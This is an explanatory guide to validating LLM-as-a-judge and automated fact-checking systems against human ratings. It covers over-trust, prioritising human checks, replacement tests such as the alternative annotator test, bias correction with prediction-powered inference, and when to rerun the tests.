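The specialists gained far more from the agent than they lost, and they did better than if they had accepted all its verdicts. Their main weakness was that they had no reason to look again when the agent made the same mistake they did. This was a bigger problem than cases where they gave up a correct answer because the agent disagreed.

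These specialists had committed to a verdict before seeing the agent's, which may have protected them from over-trusting it. Most users see the model's answer first. An organisation can measure over-trust among its own checkers by giving some of them claims with wrong verdicts attached and others the same claims with no verdicts. If the first group gets 45% wrong and the second 30%, the wrong verdicts have added 15 percentage points to the error rate. A similar test with correct verdicts would show how much the tool helps. The organisation needs both figures to decide whether to use it.

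In the study by De la Fuente and colleagues, a model compared each chatbot's answer with the list of essential facts and marked possible errors and omissions. Seven analysts then made the decisions and independently reviewed 300 of them a second time. For answers to leading questions about disputed claims, a model made the decisions and analysts checked 5%, or about 30 answers. They judged the model to be 92–100% accurate, but 30 answers are too few to detect uncommon mistakes.

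### What to give to a person, and in what order

The obvious plan is to have a person check whatever the program rejects. That would miss the history of knowledge graphs, the altered quotation and any outdated deadline that the program accepted on the basis of an old page. It is better to rank claims by the harm a check is likely to prevent for each minute it takes:

priority = chance that the claim is wrong × harm if it is wrong ÷ minutes needed to check it

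Suppose a program accepts a voter-registration deadline but can't confirm a candidate's birthplace. The deadline has a 5% chance of being wrong and the birthplace 50%, but a wrong deadline would do 100 times as much harm. If each check takes five minutes, the expected harm per minute of checking is 1 for the deadline (0.05 × 100 ÷ 5) and 0.1 for the birthplace (0.5 × 1 ÷ 5). The person should check the deadline first, even though the program accepted it.

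For most factual texts, this order is a reasonable start:

| Order | What the person checks | How |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the text has to cover | Write the list before reading the text or the program's verdicts |
| 2 | Deadlines, doses, legal rules and accusations | Go to the official or original source, whatever the program's verdict |
| 3 | Other claims that the program rejected or couldn't settle | Read the evidence, and ask someone if no document has the answer |
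| 4 | Accepted claims that are recent, local or traceable to a single source | Find the original and check its date |
| 5 | Quotations and references that the program flagged | Open the source and compare it with the text |
| 6 | The emphasis of the whole text | Read it from start to finish and ask what a newcomer would conclude |
| 7 | A random sample of the remaining accepted claims | Check them without seeing the program's verdicts |

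The program can do the rest, including checking routine names and dates, comparing quotations word for word, and doing the first lookup of every reference. It can also compare the text with the person's list and mark what is missing.

The random sample helps estimate how many errors the program misses. If a person checks 60 accepted claims and finds no errors, the error rate among all accepted claims is probably below 5%, because a higher rate would produce a sample with no errors less than one time in twenty. If several of the 60 are wrong, the person should look for what they have in common, such as a local rule or an old source, and check every other claim of that kind.

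## Correcting the judge with human ratings and deciding whether it can replace the raters

With a few hundred human ratings, a developer can test whether a judge does as well as one of the raters it would replace, and can correct the judge's average scores if it favours one kind of text. A developer may need to do both for the same judge, because it can be a good substitute for any one rater on individual texts and still get the average for a whole group of texts wrong.

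### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, devised a replacement test with a yes-or-no result. At least three people score the same 50 to 100 texts, and so does the judge. The developer then leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the judge or that person is closer to the others. Suppose three teachers give an essay 4, 3 and 5, and the judge gives it 4. Distance here is the root mean square of the differences from the other two teachers' scores:

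| Teacher left out | Other two scores | Teacher's distance | Judge's distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (4) | 3 and 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie |
| B (3) | 4 and 5 | 1.58 | 0.71 | Judge closer |
| C (5) | 4 and 3 | 1.58 | 0.71 | Judge closer |

After doing this for every essay, the developer has two shares for each teacher. One, ρ_judge, is the share of essays on which the judge was at least as close as the teacher. The other, ρ_teacher, is the share on which the teacher was at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both. A judge costs far less than a teacher, so the test lets it do slightly worse. It beats the teacher if a t-test shows that

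ρ_teacher − ρ_judge < ε

where ε is the allowance for cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge passes if it beats at least half the raters after a correction for running several tests at once. With three raters, that takes two p-values below 0.018 or all three below 0.027.

The choice of allowance can decide whether the judge beats the teacher. Suppose that on 100 essays the judge is at least as close as teacher A on 72, and the teacher is at least as close as the judge on 74. With an allowance (ε) of 0.2, the p-value is about 0.008 and the judge beats the teacher. With 0.1, it is about 0.14 and the judge doesn't. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, models passed on almost every dataset when ε was above 0.3 and failed on almost every dataset when it was below 0.05. A developer should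 therefore choose the allowance before seeing any results. The suggested allowances are largest for experts, whose ratings cost most, but mistakes in expert work can be serious, so a hospital might reasonably choose an allowance smaller than 0.2.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. All six passed at inferring star ratings from restaurant reviews. None passed at rating news summaries at first, but two did after the researchers added four rated examples to the prompt.

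More recent results on student work look better. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) tried 523 prompt configurations across 15 open-weight models on 631 German-language answers by economics and medicine students. Models passed the test on 90 of 103 marking criteria. With so many configurations to choose from, some will pass by luck, so a school that copies this approach should choose its configuration using one part of the rated answers and run the test on the rest. Baumartz and colleagues also conclude that validation against human ratings is still necessary.

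### What a pass leaves open

A judge can pass this test without being able to rank texts, because the test only measures how close its scores are to the other raters' scores. Suppose the quality of the texts has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and each expert's scores vary around a text's average with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the errors are normally distributed, a judge that gives every text the overall average will be closer to two of the experts than the third expert is on about 62% of texts, so it would pass easily.

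Something like this happened with the news summaries. Experts gave 89% of them a 5 for factual consistency, and Mistral 7B often did too. On that criterion, it was at least as close as an expert in 87% of cases, compared with about 45% for the other models. But its correlation with the experts over all four criteria was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare scores more weight. Reporting the rank correlation within each source next to the test result is also sensible.

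A judge can also pass despite a large bias. Suppose its scores have a random error of 0.5 points and it overrates machine-written texts by 0.6. On those texts, it will still be closer to two experts than the third expert is about 54% of the time, because an expert's random error is larger than the judge's bias and random error combined. Over 100 texts, the expert's random errors average out to about 0.1 points, but the judge's bias stays at 0.6. A pass therefore supports using the judge in place of one rater on individual texts, but not using its averages to compare human and machine writing.

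The test also can't reveal a bias that the raters share, because it measures the judge only against their consensus. For example, non-experts preferred the machine-written five-sentence stories, while experts preferred the human ones. A judge that also favored the machine-written stories would pass when tested against the non-experts, while one that agreed with the experts might fail. Recruiting more non-experts wouldn't help. If only one expert is available, Calderon and colleagues suggest testing whether the judge or a non-expert comes closer to that expert's scores. They warn that a judge can look good simply because the human raters are poor, so researchers should always report how well the raters agreed.

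### When different people rate different texts

The alternative annotator test needs each person to rate many texts. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated only ten pairs each, which was too few for a useful result. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of the texts and three human ratings of each, replaces one of the three with the judge's, and recomputes Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the judge may increase disagreement (1 minus alpha) by at most 10%. If people alone have an alpha of 0.50, alpha with the judge included must stay above about 0.45 in at least 95% of the samples.

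A judge that can't rank texts is less likely to pass this version of the test. If three people have an alpha of 0.50, replacing one of them with a judge that gives every text the average score lowers alpha to about 0.25. Omar and colleagues ran 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 35.3% of the 201 combinations tried. Choosing the best of five prompting methods for each combination raised this to 47.3%, though choosing after seeing the results probably adds some passes by chance. About 100 texts were often enough for the test.

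The researchers recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, because below that the raters have little agreement for the judge to preserve. The test also misses shared bias, and a judge can pass while disagreeing with a minority of the raters. Where groups of readers have different tastes, the developer should run the test separately for each group.

### Correcting the averages

A judge that can't replace the raters can still reduce the number of ratings they have to provide. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the method for scientific predictions such as protein structures, and researchers now apply it to LLM judges. The judge scores every text, people score a random sample, and

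corrected average = judge's average over all texts + average of (human score − judge's score) over the rated sample

Suppose a judge gives a large collection of human-written texts an average of 4.1 and machine-written texts 4.8. On the rated samples, experts score the human texts 0.3 points higher than the judge does and the machine texts 0.6 points lower:

| | Human-written | Machine-written |
|---|---|---|
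| Judge's average | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Experts minus judge | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| Average with a separate correction for each source | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Average with one pooled correction (−0.15) | 3.95 | 4.65 |

Correcting the judge's scores separately for human and machine texts reverses the ranking. The pooled correction lowers both averages by the same amount, so the machine texts stay 0.7 points ahead, whereas the experts put them 0.2 points behind. It therefore leaves the judge's 0.9-point bias toward machine texts in place.

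The corrected averages are still estimates. With n rated texts and N texts scored by the judge, the 95% margin of error for one source is

1.96 × √(σ_d²/n + σ_J²/N)

where σ_d is the standard deviation of the differences between human and judge scores, and σ_J that of the judge's scores. If σ_d is 0.8 and the developer has 100 rated texts from each source, the margin for the gap between the sources is about ±0.22. The experts' 0.2-point preference for human writing could then be anything from −0.02 to 0.42, so the order of the sources remains uncertain. With 400 rated texts from each, the margin is about ±0.11 and the human texts are clearly ahead.

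Those margins are calculated as if the judge had scored so many texts that its own averages were exact. If it scored 1,000 texts from each source and σ_J is 0.7, the margins grow to 0.23 and 0.13, so the assumption matters little here. A developer who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.2 needs about 250 rated texts per source. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with free software for planning sample sizes.

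How much the judge saves depends on its correlation with the human scores. A later version of the method, PPI++, gives the judge's scores less weight when they track people's poorly. With the best weight and a very large number of texts scored by the judge, the number of ratings needed for a given precision falls by the square of the correlation:

| Correlation between judge and human scores | Human ratings needed, where people alone would need 100 |
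|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 19 |

A judge whose scores have a correlation of only 0.3 with human ratings is hardly worth setting up for this purpose. The corrected average would be sound, but it would need nearly as many human ratings as an average computed without the judge.

The texts that people rate have to be a random sample. If people rate only short texts, or ones the judge scored highly, the correction will be wrong for the rest. The sample also has to exclude texts that the developer used to write the prompt, because the judge may do unusually well on them. Correcting human-written and machine-written texts separately requires knowing who or what wrote each one, so a teacher who suspects that some students used a chatbot can't do it. The method also doesn't improve the ranking of individual texts, because it shifts every score from the same source by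 the same amount.

### Why each source needs its own correction

Human ratings are expensive, so developers have a reason to measure a judge's errors once and reuse the result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction for yes-or-no verdicts that permits this under certain conditions. If a judge accepts a share t of true claims and a share f of false ones, then

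true share = (accepted share − f) / (t − f)

The imaginary fact-checker described earlier accepted 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. It accepted 66% of the claims in machine-written texts. The formula gives (0.66 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.60, which is the actual share of true claims in those texts.

The answer is right only because the checker has the same error rates on both sources. Suppose it accepts 45% of the false claims in machine-written texts, perhaps because those texts are more fluent, but the developer uses the 30% measured on human-written texts. The checker now accepts 72% of all claims in the machine-written texts, and the formula gives 0.70. The smaller t − f is, the more the division magnifies such a mismatch.

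Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case in real data where applying the same correction to two models made their comparison worse. Google's Gemma 3 answered biology questions correctly 4.8 percentage points more often than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but a judge from the company Mistral scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. The correction widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49, so the result was further from the truth but still looked precise. The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, accepting the right ones only 9 points more often, compared with 38 points for Qwen.

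Separate PPI++ corrections correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times its true lead. Fiedler recommends reporting t − f separately for each source, and making a weaker claim when it is low or differs between sources. Both sources in this case were language models. Human and machine writing may differ more than two models' answers do, so a developer should assume that each needs its own correction until the ratings show otherwise.

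### Teaching the judge with expert verdicts

Human ratings can also go into the prompt, where they may change the judge's verdicts instead of adjusting its averages afterwards. Zhao and colleagues did this for literature reviews with LitJudge, which used Qwen3-235B, the model that had placed the human drafts eighth out of ten. For each comparison, LitJudge added expert material to the prompt. A program reduced the drafts to their headings and opening sentences, then found up to three past comparisons of similarly organised drafts. It also found up to three comparisons on similar topics, and both sets included the experts' verdicts. The prompt also contained three research gaps from human-written reviews as examples of good suggestions.

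Spearman's rho between the judge's ranking of the contestants and the experts' ranking rose from 0.467 to 0.792 on overall usefulness. The largest improvement was on research suggestions, from 0.430 to 0.842, while literature coverage barely changed (0.552 to 0.576). The same number of randomly chosen examples raised rho on overall usefulness to 0.634, so about half of that improvement came from having any expert verdicts in the prompt.

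The rise to 0.792 doesn't prove that the bias against human drafts has gone. The earlier calculation of how low a judge can have ranked them gives these limits, again assuming that each judge ranked the same ten contestants:

| Judge | Rho, plain prompt | Rho, LitJudge prompt | Lowest possible place for human drafts with LitJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.467 | 0.792 | Sixth |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.636 | 0.673 | Seventh |
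| GPT-5.4 | 0.770 | 0.952 | Third |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.809 | 0.976 | Second |

LitJudge must therefore have removed most of any such bias from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Qwen3 could still rank five AI systems above the human drafts.

These correlations also describe a ranking of ten contestants, with each contestant's scores averaged over many drafts. They are weak evidence of how well a model judges single texts. With the plain prompt, Qwen3 was far less reliable at judging single texts than at ranking AI systems. Zhao and colleagues call LitJudge's result comparable to the consistency between experts, but they measured that consistency as agreement on individual comparisons, which is a different quantity. They recommend LitJudge for development and triage, not as a replacement for expert review.

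The mix of examples in a prompt can introduce a new bias. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that a judge inflated its scores when most of its examples were positive, but did not deflate them when most were negative. Balancing the examples removed the inflation but left the judge unreliable on individual items. Experts usually preferred the human literature reviews, so a judge given typical examples could learn to prefer whatever reads like a human draft. This bias would look like better judgement until an AI system wrote a better review than the human one. A developer can guard against this by including examples in which the AI draft won.

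### Correcting essay scores trait by trait

For student essays, a simpler remedy is to estimate how harsh the judge is and add the difference back. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, measured how many human-scored essays this takes, using nearly 40,000 essays from three collections. They increased the sample in steps of five until a 95% interval for the judge's average error excluded zero. These are results for their best judge, Llama 3.1 70B, on five-point scales, with a short prompt that only named the traits:

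| Trait | Judge minus human score | Essays needed to detect the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | −1.04 | 5 |
| Conventions, such as spelling and punctuation | −1.05 | 5 |
| Cohesion | −0.12 | 70–85 |
| Organisation | −0.24 | 25–525 |
| Content | +0.18 | 95–100 |

The ranges come from different parts of each collection. With a longer prompt that included the full marking scheme, the judge's bias on content fell to +0.02. In one part of the collection, no bias was detectable even with 6,508 essays.

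Small samples were enough to detect the judge's bias on the low-level traits because it scored them much more harshly than the human raters did. The sample sizes follow roughly from n = (1.96 × s/b)², where b is the average bias and s is the standard deviation of the differences between judge and human. Failing to detect a bias on content therefore suggests that the bias is probably small. At the sizes in the table, a new sample would reveal a bias as small as the one on cohesion only about half the time. Doubling the number of essays would raise the chance to about 80%.

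Detecting a bias takes fewer essays than correcting it. The published figures imply that the differences between the judge's and the raters' grammar scores have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. Five essays would therefore be enough to show that the judge is too harsh, but the correction would have a margin of error of at least half a point. Reducing that margin to 0.1 points takes about 150 essays.

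Kucia and colleagues recommend correcting such biases before resorting to further training of the model. Their figures suggest that removing the average bias would raise weighted kappa from 0.20 to about 0.49 for grammar, but only from 0.39 to about 0.40 for content. The judge's content scores are about right on average but too often wrong for individual essays, and adding a constant can't fix that.

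### Do the gains carry over?

A correction applies only to the set-up in which it was measured. On the same essays, Llama's bias on cohesion was −0.12 with the short prompt and −0.55 with the full marking scheme. A school that measured the bias with the short prompt and then switched to the full marking scheme would add back far too little.

The evidence on new subjects is more encouraging. Zhao and colleagues report that LitJudge's improvement held up in areas of AI research that they had set aside for testing. In a small biology trial, rho rose from 0.590 to 0.883. But the AI drafts in biology came from systems that were also in the main study, so the trial doesn't show how well LitJudge would rate a new model's writing. Judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones far more often than they chose GPT-3.5's, which suggests that a correction for one model's texts could be quite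 inaccurate for its successor's.

Changing genre is riskier than changing topic. Even among psychology assignments, the same models ranked work well at one university and poorly at two others. Calderon and colleagues advise running their test separately in each domain and reporting how many domains the judge passed in. They acknowledge that nobody has a good solution for a judge used across hundreds of domains, where hiring three raters for each would be impractical.

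### Deciding how to use the judge

The developer should first write down what the scores will decide, whose judgement counts, how large a machine-text bias is tolerable and what allowance for cost to use. Three of those raters then score about 100 randomly chosen texts from each source, and the judge scores the same texts. If the raters' alpha is below 0.2, the developer should stop and define the criterion more clearly, because a comparison with such raters means little. Otherwise, the results point to one of four outcomes:

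| Outcome | When to choose it |
|---|---|
| Replace the raters | The judge passes the replacement test in every genre and source it will score, ranks texts within each source about as well as a rater does, and any machine-text bias is within the limit |
| Use the judge with sampled human ratings | The decision depends on averages, the source of every text is known, and the judge's scores correlate with people's well enough to save a useful number of ratings |
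| Use it only to sort or flag | The judge ranks texts usefully within a source but not reliably enough to decide individual cases, and a person makes each decision |
| Do not use it | Its rankings within a source are close to random, its scores bunch at the top of the scale, or checking it would cost as much as having people do the rating |

Finding no significant bias isn't enough to justify replacing the raters, since a small sample can miss a large bias. Suppose the largest acceptable bias is 0.3 points. Estimates of 0.1 ± 0.11 and 0.1 ± 0.30 are both statistically indistinguishable from zero, but only the first is precise enough to show that the bias is within the limit. With the second, the true bias could be 0.4. With only 100 texts per source, it will be unclear whether many judges are within the limit, and the developer will need more ratings before replacing anyone.

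Whether a judge can replace human raters depends on the job. The judge in the worked example has a machine-text bias of 0.9 points, so its raw averages can't show whether a new model writes as well as people do. Its averages can show this once they are corrected using human ratings of 400 texts from each source. In a supervised exam, where people wrote every essay, the bias is irrelevant, and the judge might replace a second marker if it passes the test on those essays.

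If the judge favors machine-written text, using it to sort a mix of human and machine stories can fill an editor's shortlist with machine-written ones. It's safer to have the judge choose which texts get a second reading, and to have a person also read a random sample of the rest.

### When to repeat the tests

Some changes leave the old human ratings usable, which makes a new test cheap:

| Change | What to do |
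|---|---|
| A new judge model, prompt or rating scale for the judge | Have the judge score the already rated texts again and rerun every test |
| A new model writing the texts | Have people rate a random sample of its texts |
| A new genre, exam question or group of students | Have people rate a random sample of the new texts |
| A new audience or marking scheme | Collect new ratings from the people whose judgement now counts |

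A developer who tries many prompts on the same rated texts will eventually find one that works well on those texts by luck, so it helps to set some rated texts aside for the final test.

Providers can also change a model without changing its name. Once a month, the developer can have the judge rescore a fixed set of 50 texts, which needs no human ratings. If the scores move by more than they do between ordinary repeat runs, the tests are out of date. This check won't catch a change in the texts being judged, so people should also rate about 40 new ones from each source every few months. If the differences between human and judge scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, and the original correction came from 100 texts, a shift in the correction of more than about 0.3 points is unlikely to be chance, and the developer should replace the old correction with a newly measured one.
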